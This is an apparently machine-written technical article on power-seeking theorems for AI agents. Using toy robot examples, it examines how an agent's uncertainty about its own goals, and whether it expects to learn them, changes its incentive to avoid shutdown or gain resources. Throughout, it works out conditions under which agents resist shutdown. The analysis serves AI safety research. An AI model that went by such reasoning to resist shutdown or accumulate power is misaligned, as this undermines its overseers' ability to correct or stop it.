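# Power-seeking by agents that hold a probability distribution over their own goals

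## What the power-seeking results say and whose uncertainty they describe

In the theory of artificial agents, power-seeking is behaviour, such as acquiring resources, keeping options open or avoiding shutdown, that an agent adopts because it helps with some further goal. An agent built to prove theorems and one built to grow tomatoes have quite different goals, but both would fail if somebody switched them off early, and both could use more money and more computers. Instrumental convergence is the general claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means.

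From 2019 onward, researchers proved versions of this claim for simple model worlds. The agents in their proofs know their own goals exactly. But an agent could also be uncertain about its goal and assign a credence (a probability) to each of several candidates. If it maximizes expected utility, it would then choose whatever does best on average across them. The existing theorems do not settle whether such uncertainty gives an agent more reason to seek power or less, because of what they prove and, in particular, what their probabilities represent.

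### A robot with five states

The theorems concern Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step choice in reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward). A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action.

In a simple example, a robot starts at its Dock, where it can shut down or carry on into the Hall. Shutting down takes it to a state called Off, which it can never leave. In the Hall, it can stay indefinitely or enter either the Workshop or the Garden, and it can never leave either of those rooms. The robot's policy is the rule that determines what it does in each state. "Carry on, then enter the Workshop" is one policy, and "shut down" is another.

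A reward function gives every state a number, and the agent tries to accumulate these numbers over time. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for each step in the Workshop, 0.6 in Off, 0.3 in the Hall, and 0 in the Garden or at the Dock. The robot can receive reward while shut down because the number only measures how well a state fits its goal, and being off would fit a goal such as "use no electricity" very well. Reward is multiplied by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step into the future.

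At γ = 0.9, shutting down is worth 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.81 × 0.6 and so on, which comes to 5.4. Going through the Hall to the Workshop is worth 0.27 for the step in the Hall and 8.1 for all the steps after it, or 8.37 in total, so a robot with this goal goes to the Workshop. An impatient robot with the same rewards and γ = 0.2 would shut down, because shutting down is then worth 0.15 and the Workshop route 0.11.

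When outcomes are uncertain, the agent calculates its expected utility by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. If the Hall door jammed one time in five and left the robot in Off, carrying on at γ = 0.9 would have an expected utility of 0.8 × 8.37 + 0.2 × 5.4, or about 7.78, which is still higher than 5.4. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility from any state.

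### From "drives" to POWER

The informal claim predates the mathematics. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2008) described tendencies, including self-protection and the acquisition of resources, that Omohundro expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracted them. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gave the idea its usual form, instrumental convergence, and paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal. Instrumental convergence limits how much this variety of goals affects behaviour. Bostrom argued that some instrumental values raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so a broad spectrum of intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

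Critics replied that this reads human ambition into machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to make the dispute more rigorous by proving what optimal agents usually do in a given environment. Alexander Turner said on the podcast AXRP that the paper grew out of his earlier work on a method that penalizes an agent for changing its ability to achieve randomly generated goals. In experiments, the method also seemed to protect the agent's ability to achieve a goal that nobody had told it about. Turner had no formal explanation for this, and he wrote the paper to find one.

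Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it for each state s with a quantity they write in capitals:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

R is a reward function, and V\*<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) is the reward an agent can expect from state s onward if it follows the best policy for R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't control. 𝔼 is the average over a distribution 𝒟 of reward functions. The factor (1 − γ)/γ rescales the total to the size of a single step's reward, because otherwise the sums would grow without bound as γ approaches 1.

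In the robot example, let 𝒟 assign each state a reward between 0 and 1, uniformly and independently. In Off the robot has no choices, so its optimal value is R(Off)/(1 − γ). Subtracting R(Off) leaves γR(Off)/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves R(Off). Its average is 1/2, so Off has a POWER of 1/2. In the Hall the same steps leave the highest of three rewards, because the robot can stay there or move to either room. The average of the highest of n uniform draws is n/(n + 1), so the Hall has a POWER of 3/4. Both figures hold at every discount factor.

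An action seeks POWER compared with another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. The robot therefore seeks POWER when it continues into the Hall and gives some up when it enters the Workshop, where its POWER is 1/2 again. Optimal agents routinely give up POWER, because options are useful only if the agent eventually takes one.

POWER depends heavily on 𝒟. For example, if 𝒟 puts all its weight on a reward function that gives 1 for Off and 0 everywhere else, Off has the highest POWER of any state. To claim that the Hall offers more power than Off in general, Turner and colleagues therefore had to find a sense in which this holds across many distributions.

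### What "most reward functions" means

Turner and colleagues prove two central results. First, a state with more options has more POWER for most distributions over reward functions. Second, an action that keeps more options open tends to lead to more POWER and is optimal for most reward functions.

"More options" has a strict meaning here. Each policy yields a record of how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted. State s has more options than state s′ if, after some state labels are swapped, the records available from s include every worthwhile record available from s′, plus others. From Off, the only available record is of staying in Off forever. From the Hall, the robot can stay in the Hall forever, which gives the same record with the labels swapped, or it can end up in the Workshop or the Garden. The result on actions also requires some conditions on the state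 where the agent chooses. The Dock meets them because the robot has only two ways out and can never return.

"Most" needs a definition too, since there are infinitely many reward functions and no obvious way to count them. Turner and colleagues take a reward function and reassign its values to the states in every possible order. The resulting set of reward functions is the original function's orbit. A comparison holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, it is true for at least as many members as the reverse comparison is. This definition allows ties, so they add a condition under which the reverse comparison does not also hold for most reward functions.

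The proof idea for the robot is to swap the rewards of Off and the Hall. If shutting down is strictly better under some reward function, Off must have a higher reward than the Hall, since otherwise the robot could do at least as well by staying in the Hall forever. After the swap, with all other rewards unchanged, staying in the Hall is worth exactly what shutting down was worth before, and Off is worth less, so carrying on is strictly better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so each arrangement of rewards that favours shutting down has at least one counterpart of its own that favours carrying on, whatever the discount factor.

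We can also count the ways to assign the rewards 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 to Off, the Hall, the Workshop and the Garden. There are 24. We can leave out the reward at the Dock because the robot leaves the Dock at once whatever that reward is. How these 24 split depends on how patient the robot is.

| Discount factor γ | Orders that favour carrying on | Orders that favour shutting down |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 12 |
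| 0.5 | 16 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 6 |

A very impatient robot compares only its two possible next states, Off and the Hall, and neither has an advantage. A patient robot compares the states where it could end up, so it shuts down only if Off has the highest of the four rewards. The 12–12 split shows that "most" can mean as little as half of a single orbit.

We can count distributions over reward functions in the same way, by rearranging which state gets which share of the distribution. If a distribution treats all states alike, as the uniform one above does, rearranging changes nothing, so its orbit has only one member. The Hall then has more POWER than Off for that distribution, rather than only for most distributions in the orbit.

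Turner and colleagues show that agents that care only about their long-run average reward (the limiting case γ = 1) tend not to end up in any given state if they could remain forever in another. Shutdown is usually a state that an agent would remain in forever, with no way to reach the others, so these agents tend to avoid it. In their Pac-Man example, a ghost can kill the player immediately, but survival makes thousands of other long-run outcomes possible. Most reward functions over the game's states favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the usual score.

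An optimal action can nevertheless lead to a state with less POWER. In one small environment from Turner and colleagues, one exit leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with a POWER of 2/3. When rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution, the exit to the state with less POWER is optimal two-thirds of the time. The two measures differ because POWER averages how much value an agent can get, while the probability that an action is optimal depends only on how often it is the best choice.

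Turner and colleagues also state limits to their results. The results cover finite, fully observable environments and assume optimal policies, which real training rarely produces. The required symmetries may fail in irregular environments. There is some dispute over what follows for real systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, denies that such theorems establish power-seeking on a catastrophic scale. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts instrumental convergence but sees limits to its predictive use.

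### Agents that are not optimal and agents that come out of training

The argument does not require optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces it with retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing one of its inputs, for example its utility function, can redirect its choice from one set of outcomes to another. The paper returns to Pac-Man and reduces it to three endings: death by ghost, a cherry and an apple. Of the six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these endings, two give death the highest utility and four give it to a fruit.

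For a maximizer, this is the same argument as before, but the counting also works for other procedures, including a learning algorithm that tries out actions, estimates their rewards and then picks the one that looks best. In general, suppose that for every input that leads the agent to outcomes in a set A, there are n rearranged inputs that lead it to outcomes in a set B, and that no two of these rearrangements coincide. Then in every orbit, at least n times as many inputs lead to B as to A. The 18–6 split for the patient robot is the case n = 3, since Off can swap rewards with the Hall, the Workshop or the Garden.

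The result does not apply to agents that are not retargetable, such as one that runs into the ghost whatever its inputs, or one too weak to reach the alternatives. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, which never learns to leave the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of reward could make it go elsewhere. They speculate that better training algorithms will be more retargetable, and that the tendency toward power will therefore grow with capability, but their theorem does not prove this.

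Another gap is that training shapes an agent's goal, so the goal is not drawn at random from all possible reward functions. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask how much training narrows the possible goals. They define the training-compatible goal set as the reward functions for which the trained agent's actions were the best available in every state it met during training. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training. An agent that values the coin and an agent that values the end of the level behave identically there, but they behave differently once the coin is moved.

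Krakovna and Kramar's proof relies on the fact that training does not constrain the rewards of states the agent never visited, so those rewards can be rearranged freely and the reward function stays within the training-compatible set. Suppose the agent is in a new situation where it can shut down, and call a state recurrent if the agent can keep returning to it. If the agent is patient enough, swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and a recurrent state turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that does not. If this swap works for n recurrent states, the agent avoids shutdown under at least a fraction n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals. If the robot had never seen any of its five states in training, the swap would always work for the Hall, and it would work for the Workshop and the Garden when γ is above 1/2. Then n = 3, so the robot would carry on under at least 3/4 of these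 goals. The actual share can be higher, because Krakovna and Kramar count the reward for shutdown only once, whereas Turner and colleagues let it accrue at every step. With the rewards 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 and γ = 0.9, counting the shutdown reward once makes shutting down worth at most 0.9, while carrying on is worth at least 4.86, so all 24 orders favour carrying on instead of 18.

The assumptions are strong, as Krakovna and Kramar acknowledge. The agent has to learn a goal, and training has to pick that goal uniformly from the compatible set. Rewards cannot be negative. The new situation must also be so far from training that the agent cannot get from it to any state it has seen before. The uniform choice is the most important assumption for turning a count of goals into a forecast about an agent, and the theorem does not justify it.

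### The observer's doubt and the agent's own

Each agent in the theorems on optimal policies knows its goal, even though each of these results involves a distribution or a count over reward functions. The optimal value in the POWER formula is the value for an agent that follows the best policy for R, and an agent that did not know R generally could not identify that policy.

Any uncertainty in these results is an observer's uncertainty about the agent's reward function. Turner and colleagues introduce the distribution as "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function". The observer might be an engineer about to deploy a system without knowing the exact form of its reward, or a theorist thinking about agents that do not exist yet. The theorems also apply to a distribution with all its weight on one reward function. In that case nobody is uncertain, and "most" refers only to a count of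 permutations. To make a forecast, an observer must also assume that the permutations are about equally likely. Turner and colleagues concede that they may not be, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

If an observer accepts that premise for the patient robot, she can put the chance that it will carry on at three in four. Her figure is taken over many possible robots, each certain of its goal, and a quarter of them would go straight to Off.

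Now take a single robot that is itself in doubt. It has a credence of 1/4 that its goal is to spend its time in Off, and the same credence for the Hall, the Workshop and the Garden. Its probabilities match the observer's exactly, but its problem is a different one. The possible robots in the observer's mind can go to four different places between them, while this robot has to settle on one policy and judge it by all four candidate goals together. Writing π for a policy and 𝒞 for the agent's credence, one can set the two quantities next to each other:

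$$\text{observer's average: }\;\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_R(s)\Big]\qquad\qquad \text{agent's best: }\;\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal C}\Big[V^{\pi}_R(s)\Big]$$

In the observer's average, the maximum is inside the brackets, so each reward function gets its own optimal policy. The agent must average over its candidate goals before it maximizes, so it has to choose one policy for all of them. When 𝒟 and 𝒞 are the same distribution, the agent's best value can never exceed the observer's average, because no policy can do better on a candidate goal than the policy that is optimal for it. POWER, which is based on the observer's average, may therefore overstate what a state is worth to an agent that is uncertain about its goals. Similarly, the claim that most reward functions favour carrying on does not imply that an agent with credence in all of those reward functions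 would carry on.

Such an agent might, for example, be unsure what its training made it value. The training-compatible goal set fits this case well. An agent that studied its own behaviour in CoinRun would find no evidence about whether it values coins or the ends of levels, and neither would an engineer. Unless it could inspect itself more directly, it would have to spread its credence over both.

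An agent could also know its current goal but doubt whether it would endorse that goal on reflection. It would then be uncertain about which goal it might arrive at after more thought, and no record of its past training would resolve that uncertainty. People have similar doubts about moral questions.

Finally, an agent may be unsure how it will act later. The robot at the Dock could have a credence of one half that it will turn toward the Garden once it is in the Hall. If its present goal is clear, this is just another uncertain fact about what happens next, much like the jammed door. It becomes uncertainty about goals in the full sense only if the robot treats its later choices as evidence of what it wanted all along. The off-switch game differs from all these cases because its robot is unsure about the preferences of the human it serves.

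For each of them, one can ask whether averaging over candidate goals makes the Hall more or less attractive, relative to Off, than it would be to an agent that knew its goal. The answer depends partly on whether the robot will find out its goal before a door locks behind it, and whether it can influence what it finds out. The number of rooms beyond the Hall alone does not determine it. The robot can average over goals only if the numbers that different candidate goals assign to the same room are on a common scale.

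## An agent that will never learn its goal

Suppose the robot at the Dock has credence in several candidate goals and will never learn more about which one is its own. This is the simplest kind of goal uncertainty to analyse. The robot behaves exactly like one that is certain of a single goal, the mean reward function. This function gives each state the average of its rewards under the candidate goals, weighted by the robot's credence in each goal.

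### Why only the average matters

Write f<sup>π</sup>(s) for the discounted number of visits to state s under policy π. Turner and colleagues define the value of a policy as the sum, over all states, of these visits multiplied by the state's reward. If the agent has credence c<sub>i</sub> in the candidate goal R<sub>i</sub>, the expected value of π is therefore

$$\sum_i c_i V^{\pi}_{R_i}=\sum_i c_i\sum_s f^{\pi}(s)R_i(s)=\sum_s f^{\pi}(s)\sum_i c_iR_i(s)=V^{\pi}_{\bar R}$$

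where R̄ is the mean reward function. The middle step only changes the order of addition. The two ends are equal for every policy, so the policy that is best in expectation across the candidates is also the best one for R̄, and vice versa.

The robot's earlier goal gave 1 to the Workshop, 0.6 to Off, 0.3 to the Hall and 0 to the Garden. Suppose it now has a credence of one half in that goal and one half in a second goal that swaps the values of the Workshop and the Garden. At γ = 0.9, carrying on is worth 8.37 under either goal alone, and shutting down is worth 5.4. The mean reward function gives 0.6 to Off, 0.3 to the Hall, and 0.5 to both the Workshop and the Garden. Shutting down is still worth 5.4, but going to the Workshop or the Garden is worth only 0.27 + 4.05 = 4.32, so the robot shuts down.

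Shutting down can be best on average even if the best policy under each candidate goal keeps the agent on, because the goals may require the agent to do different things while it is on. But if shutting down is at least as good as every other policy under each candidate goal, it is also at least as good on average.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, treat this as a standard result about Markov decision processes, where doubt about the reward makes no difference once the agent has taken the average. They add that the argument assumes the agent cannot learn more about its reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), a paper on training models to infer rewards from behaviour, adapts an older proof by Ramachandran and Amir to environments with infinitely many states, provided that total rewards are bounded. The proof assumes that the goal and the course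 of events are independent. If the Garden door were more likely to jam when the robot's true goal was the Garden, the robot could use a jammed door as evidence about its goal.

An agent that maximizes the average can also choose an option that isn't the best one under any of its candidate goals. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that makes office supplies for a human whose preferences it doesn't fully know. It can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose it thinks it equally likely that only paperclips matter and that only staples do, with each useful item worth 1. Making 90 of one kind has an expected value of 45, while making 50 of each is worth 50 either way. The robot therefore makes 50 of each, although it would make only one kind if it were certain of either goal.

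All of this assumes the agent judges a policy by its average result. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted trained models to keep a range of behaviours, and observed that standard training on a distribution of reward functions often collapses to average behaviour. Their method instead samples several actions and, for each reward function, counts only the best one. Suppose there are two equally likely goals, each of which rewards only its own action. Trying the same action twice scores 1/2 on average. If the model chooses each attempt by a fair coin toss, the pair includes the right action three times out of four, so the average score is 3/4. An agent that maximizes ordinary expected utility gains nothing from the coin toss, because it acts only once and would still score 1/2 on average.

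The theorems about power-seeking apply to individual reward functions, so they also apply to the mean. The robot's mean rewards of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 can be assigned to its four destinations in 12 ways, and at γ = 0.9 carrying on is better under nine of them. The robot in the example has one of the other three. The theorems still hold for agents like it, but they only count the assignments under which an action is better. They do not measure how much better it is, which averaging can change a lot.

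### Shutdown or three end states

The size of the effect is easy to calculate in a simplified version of the robot's choice. An agent can accept shutdown, or it can stay on and pick one of three end states. It cares only about the reward of the state where it ends up. For each candidate goal, the rewards of all four states, including shutdown, are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

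An agent that is certain of its goal prefers to stay on with probability 3/4, because each of the four states is equally likely to have the highest reward. The best of the three end states has an average reward of 3/4 and shutdown has an average of 1/2, so staying on gains 1/4 on average, counting the cases where it would be a loss.

In the next case, the agent has equal credence in n candidate goals with independently drawn rewards. As before, the probability that the agent prefers to stay on is an observer's credence, not the agent's.

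The agent acts on each state's mean reward over the candidate goals. These means still come from the same distribution for every state, so each state is equally likely to have the highest mean. The probability that the agent prefers to stay on is therefore exactly 3/4, however many candidate goals it has.

The gain does shrink, because the means crowd together around 1/2. A single uniform reward has a standard deviation of 1/√12, or about 0.289, and the average of n independent ones has a standard deviation of 0.289/√n. For all but the smallest n, these averages roughly follow a bell curve. The highest of three draws from a bell curve is on average 0.846 standard deviations above its centre, so

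$$\text{average gain from staying on}\;\approx\;0.846\times\frac{0.289}{\sqrt n}\;\approx\;\frac{0.24}{\sqrt n}$$

The approximation is good even for small n. With two candidates, the exact gain is 0.175 and the formula gives 0.173. With 100 candidates, the gain is about 0.024, a tenth of the gain for an agent that knows its goal.

### What a small cost does

A small penalty for resisting shutdown can easily deter an agent that prefers to stay on by a very small margin. Suppose resisting lowers the agent's utility by 0.1 under every candidate goal. An agent that is certain of its goal still stays on 65% of the time. The last column below gives the probabilities for the other agents, calculated with the bell-curve approximation.

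| Candidate goals | Average gain from staying on | Chance of staying on if it is free | Chance of staying on if it costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 75% | 65% |
| 4 | 0.12 | 75% | 55% |
| 25 | 0.05 | 75% | 24% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 75% | 2% |

The drawback of staying on has to be one that the candidate goals share, or it would partly average out too. Delay is a natural example, since all the candidates discount the future. For an agent with 100 candidate goals, typical mean rewards are 0.524 for its best end state and 0.5 for shutdown. If staying on adds one step of delay at γ = 0.95, the end state is worth 0.498 and shutdown is better.

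Never learning its goal can also reduce the risk an agent will take to gain power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* describes a choice between a safe option and a gamble that leads to either a more powerful position or an outcome the agent dislikes. If the agent strictly prefers the powerful position to the safe option, it will accept the gamble when the risk is small enough. In the shutdown example, suppose the bad outcome is worth 0 under every candidate goal. An agent that is certain of its goal and has typical rewards, 0.75 for its best end state and 0.5 for shutdown, would accept up to a one in three chance of the bad outcome. The agent with 100 candidate goals would accept less than a 5% chance.

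Having more options partly offsets this. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) summarizes a result that a larger proportion of goals leads to power-seeking as the power at stake increases. In the example, replacing the three end states with 1,000 raises the probability of preferring to stay on from 3/4 to 1,000/1,001, again for any number of candidates. With 100 candidates, however, the gain from staying on rises only from 0.024 to about 0.094, while an agent certain of its goal would gain almost 0.5. Turner measures the strength of the tendency by the share of goals that produce it, and averaging over candidates does not reduce that share.

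### Goals that cancel and goals that agree

The robot that divides its credence equally between four goals, one each for Off, the Hall, the Workshop and the Garden, has a mean reward of 1/4 in all four places, so it has no preference between shutting down and carrying on.

The same thing happens whenever an agent's credence treats all the states alike. If the agent spreads its credence over every possible reward function, uniformly and independently for each state, its mean reward is 1/2 in every state. The Hall still has a POWER of 3/4 and Off a POWER of 1/2, but this agent expects 1/2 from both. The theorems hold for it only vacuously, because Turner and colleagues count only strict preferences and this agent has none. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* gives such flat utility functions a probability of zero, because a system with one has, in effect, no final goals. That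 assumption is reasonable for agents that know what they want, but an agent in doubt can have many candidate goals, none of them flat, and still act as though it had no goal. It would then accept shutdown if resisting lowered its expected reward even slightly.

A goal and its exact opposite cancel with only two candidates. Let one candidate give each state a reward of R and the other 1 − R. If the agent has credence p in the first, its mean reward is

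$$pR+(1-p)(1-R)=(1-p)+(2p-1)R$$

The term (1 − p) is the same for every state, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice. At p = 1/2 the other term is zero and the agent is indifferent. At p = 0.6 the agent makes the same choices as one certain of the first goal, as long as those choices carry no penalty, but the differences in expected value between its options are a fifth as large. The average gain from staying on, for example, falls from 0.25 to 0.05. Below p = 1/2 the agent pursues the opposite goal.

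At the other extreme, every candidate goal may reward the same thing. Suppose each one directly rewards the computing power the agent holds, giving 0.9 to the end state with the most computing power and 0.4 to shutdown. The means across candidates are then also 0.9 and 0.4, so the agent gains 0.5 by staying on, however many candidates there are.

This differs from a resource that merely helps with every candidate goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* proves that any agent whose utility function is not flat prefers a situation that widens its options in every direction. An idealized example is gaining all-purpose resources such as money and computing power. The mean reward function is itself a utility function, so an agent in doubt about its goal wants these resources too, but it may want them less. If the office-supplies robot were certain that only paperclips matter, doubling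 its output would gain it 90. If it were split between paperclips and staples, it would go from 50 of each to 100 of each, a gain of 50 under either goal, because it has to divide the extra capacity between them.

### How much depends on independence

Just as the agent's best value can never exceed the observer's average, its gain from staying on can never exceed the average of the gains under the separate candidates. The two gains are equal only if some single end state is best under every candidate. This holds however the candidates are related to each other. (An agent that expected to find out its goal before picking an end state would escape the limit, because it could pick a different one for each candidate.)

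The square-root rule, on the other hand, does require independence. Suppose that for any two candidates, the rewards they give to the same state have a correlation of ρ, while different states remain independent. The average gain then becomes roughly

$$0.24\,\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

as long as the means still roughly follow a bell curve. With 100 candidates and ρ = 0.25 it is about 0.12, five times the figure for independent candidates, and adding more candidates hardly lowers it further. Only the part on which the candidates disagree averages away. With two exactly opposed goals, ρ is −1 and the formula gives zero.

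The probability is 3/4 as long as the process that produces the candidates treats the four states alike and no two states tie for the highest mean. Shutdown then has a one in four chance of having the highest mean. The candidates need not be independent, and can even be nearly identical.

But shutdown may well differ from the other end states, because many goals that people would give an agent involve getting something done, and an agent that is off gets nothing done. If every candidate gives shutdown a reward of 0 and only the other three rewards are drawn at random, an agent certain of its goal gains 0.75 on average by staying on. With 100 independent candidates it still gains about 0.52, and the average gain never falls below 0.5, however many candidates there are. Even an agent with very little idea which of the other three end states to prefer is sure that any of them is better than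 being off.

How one counts the reward for shutdown can have the same effect. Krakovna and Kramar count it only once, whereas an agent that stays on keeps collecting rewards. Suppose an agent has the same mean reward m, greater than 0, in every state it could reach, including shutdown. At γ = 0.9, shutting down is worth 0.9m and staying on is worth 9m, so the agent strongly prefers to stay on even though it has no preference about which states it visits while on. The indifference of the robot with four goals therefore depends on counting the reward for Off at every step, as Turner and colleagues do. That makes sense for a goal such as "use no electricity", but much less for one such as proving theorems.

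## An agent that will be told its goal later

Suppose a robot divides its credence equally between goals for Off, the Hall, the Workshop and the Garden. If it will never learn which goal is its own, it has no preference between shutting down and carrying on. Now suppose somebody will tell it. If it is in the Hall when the message comes, it can stay there or move to the Workshop or the Garden, so it can fully satisfy three of its four candidate goals from then on, and its expected reward after the message is 3/4 per step. In Off it would still be 1/4, because the robot can't leave Off whatever it learns. Before the message, the expected reward is 1/4 per step in both places, so the robot prefers the Hall however long it expects to wait.

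The robot has this preference because it expects to learn more about its goal before some later choice. This expectation, called anticipated learning, gives an agent a reason to keep several choices open, and the extra value it adds to those choices is called their option value.

### The delayed specification game

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) worked out what such an agent should do while it waits in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, which also appears as a chapter of Turner's thesis. They describe a game between a human, who knows the true reward function, and an assistant, which has only a probability distribution over reward functions. Both can see the state of the world. At a random time, the human tells the assistant the whole reward function in a single message. The assistant learns nothing about the reward function before then, and its actions don't affect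 when the message arrives.

An Uber driver between customers is in a similar position. The driver doesn't know the next destination, so it helps to wait somewhere within easy reach of many likely customers. In the game, the unknown goal is the designer's, but the assistant tries to maximize the true reward, whatever it turns out to be. The mathematics is therefore the same for an agent that is unsure of its own goal but will learn it later.

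Once the message arrives, the agent should simply follow the best policy for the goal it has been given. The open question is how it should act until then. Suppose the message comes at step t. Up to that point, the agent can do no better than collect the mean reward R̄, just like an agent that never learns. At step t it is in some state s<sub>t</sub>, and its expected reward from there is the average of V\*<sub>R</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>, γ) over its candidate goals. By the definition of POWER, this average equals R̄(s<sub>t</sub>) plus γ/(1 − γ) times the POWER of s<sub>t</sub>. Multiplying everything by (1 − γ), to put it on the scale of a single step's reward, gives the central theorem:

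$$\text{value}=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^i\bar R(s_i)\Big]+\mathbb E\Big[\gamma^{t+1}\,\text{POWER}_{\mathcal C}(s_t,\gamma)\Big]$$

The averages run over the time of the message and the states the agent passes through. 𝒞 is the agent's own credence.

POWER can overstate what a state is worth to an agent that never learns its goal, but it is exactly right for an agent about to learn its goal, because that agent will follow a different policy for each goal. The theorem therefore uses the mean reward function for the time before the agent is told its goal, and POWER for the value it can expect afterwards.

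Turner and colleagues describe some special cases. If the mean reward is the same in every state, the agent's choices cannot change the first term, so it maximizes the second term alone. One example is an agent that spreads its credence over all reward functions, uniformly and independently for each state. Without learning, this agent would accept shutdown to avoid even a tiny penalty. With learning, it maximizes POWER alone, which is 3/4 in the Hall and 1/2 in Off. The same is true of any agent in the limiting case γ = 1, whatever its mean reward function, because a finite wait has no effect on a long-run average. Conversely, if every state has the same POWER, only the mean reward matters.

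The agent needs high POWER only in the state it occupies when the message arrives. If it knows the message will come at step 10, it can spend the first nine steps in a corridor with few exits, as long as it reaches a state with many options by the tenth. Someone who watched only the first few steps might conclude that it was giving up power.

### Shutdown or three end states, with learning

In the earlier choice between shutdown and three end states, averaging over n independent candidate goals reduced the average gain from staying on to roughly 0.24/√n. If the agent instead learns its goal after it decides to stay on but before it picks an end state, it will pick the best of the three for that goal, as an agent certain of the goal from the start would. The average gain therefore returns to 0.25, regardless of the number of candidate goals.

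Learning also changes the share of agents that prefer to stay on, which was 3/4 without learning for any number of candidates. With learning, the advantage of staying on under each candidate goal is the highest of three uniform draws minus a fourth draw, which has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.35. The agent prefers to stay on if the average advantage across its n candidate goals is positive. The standard deviation of this average is about 0.35/√n, so with many candidates the average is almost certain to be positive. The figures below for more than one candidate use a bell-curve approximation for this average.

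| Candidate goals | Will learn, staying on is free | Will learn, staying on costs 0.1 | Never learns, staying on costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 65% | 65% |
| 4 | 92% | 81% | 55% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 98% | 24% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 2% |

An agent with only one candidate goal already knows its goal, so being told it later makes no difference. If an agent has 100 candidates, shutdown is best for about 25 of them and not for the other 75. The agent has to choose before it learns which goal is its own, so it goes by the average and stays on.

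Opposed goals no longer cancel either. Take again the pair that give each state a reward of R and 1 − R, with equal credence in both. If the agent learns that the first goal is its own, it picks the end state with the highest R, and if it learns that the second is, it picks the one with the lowest. Shutdown is worth exactly 1/2 on average over the two goals, so the gain from staying on is

$$\tfrac12\max R+\tfrac12(1-\min R)-\tfrac12=\tfrac12(\max R-\min R)$$

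where the maximum and minimum are over the three end states. The average gain is 0.25 again, and it is positive unless all three end states have the same reward. Even a cost of 0.1 would deter only about one in ten agents of this kind.

An agent that expects to learn its goal will also take more risk to stay on. A typical agent with 100 candidate goals would accept up to a one in three chance of an outcome worth 0, the same as an agent that already knows its goal. If it did not expect to learn its goal, it would accept less than a 5% chance.

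In all these cases, an agent that stays on gives up the chance to shut down. If it could still shut down after learning its goal, it would have four states to choose from instead of three. The best of four is worth 4/5 on average, and staying on could never turn out worse than shutting down at once. The agent would then stay on unless shutdown were the best state under every one of its candidate goals, which has a probability of 1 in 256 with four candidates. But staying on would only postpone the decision, and the agent would still shut down if it learned that shutdown was the best state under its goal.

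### How soon the message has to come

An agent usually gives something up by waiting. To calculate how much it will give up, we can suppose that the message arrives with the same probability p at each step. Turner and colleagues recommend this assumption when the agent knows only its average wait, because it assumes the least beyond that average. For an average wait of 100 steps, p is 1%.

A constant p also makes the agent's problem much easier to solve. However long it has already waited, its prospects are the same, so it doesn't need to keep track of time. Turner and colleagues prove that until the message comes, it can act like an agent that knows its reward function, with the reward function and discount factor

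$$R'(s)=(1-p)\,\bar R(s)+p\,\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal C}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)\big],\qquad \gamma'=(1-p)\gamma$$

The reward R′ combines the mean reward with the return the agent can expect if it learns its goal in state s. The discount factor is lower than γ because at each step there is a probability p that the message arrives and the waiting ends. Problems with hidden information are generally very hard to solve, while ordinary Markov decision processes can be solved efficiently.

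Suppose every candidate goal gives Off a reward of 0.6 per step, while the rewards for the Hall, the Workshop and the Garden are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The robot can shut down and get a certain 0.6 per step, or it can wait in the Hall, where it expects 0.5 per step until the message arrives and then 0.75 per step in the best of the three rooms. If it were never going to learn its goal, it would shut down.

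In general, let an agent wait in a state with mean reward m and POWER P. Its value per step, averaged over the future with later steps discounted, is

$$w=\frac{(1-\gamma)\,m+\gamma p\,P}{(1-\gamma)+\gamma p}$$

The agent prefers waiting to a sure reward x per step, where x lies between m and P, if w is greater than x. Rearranging gives

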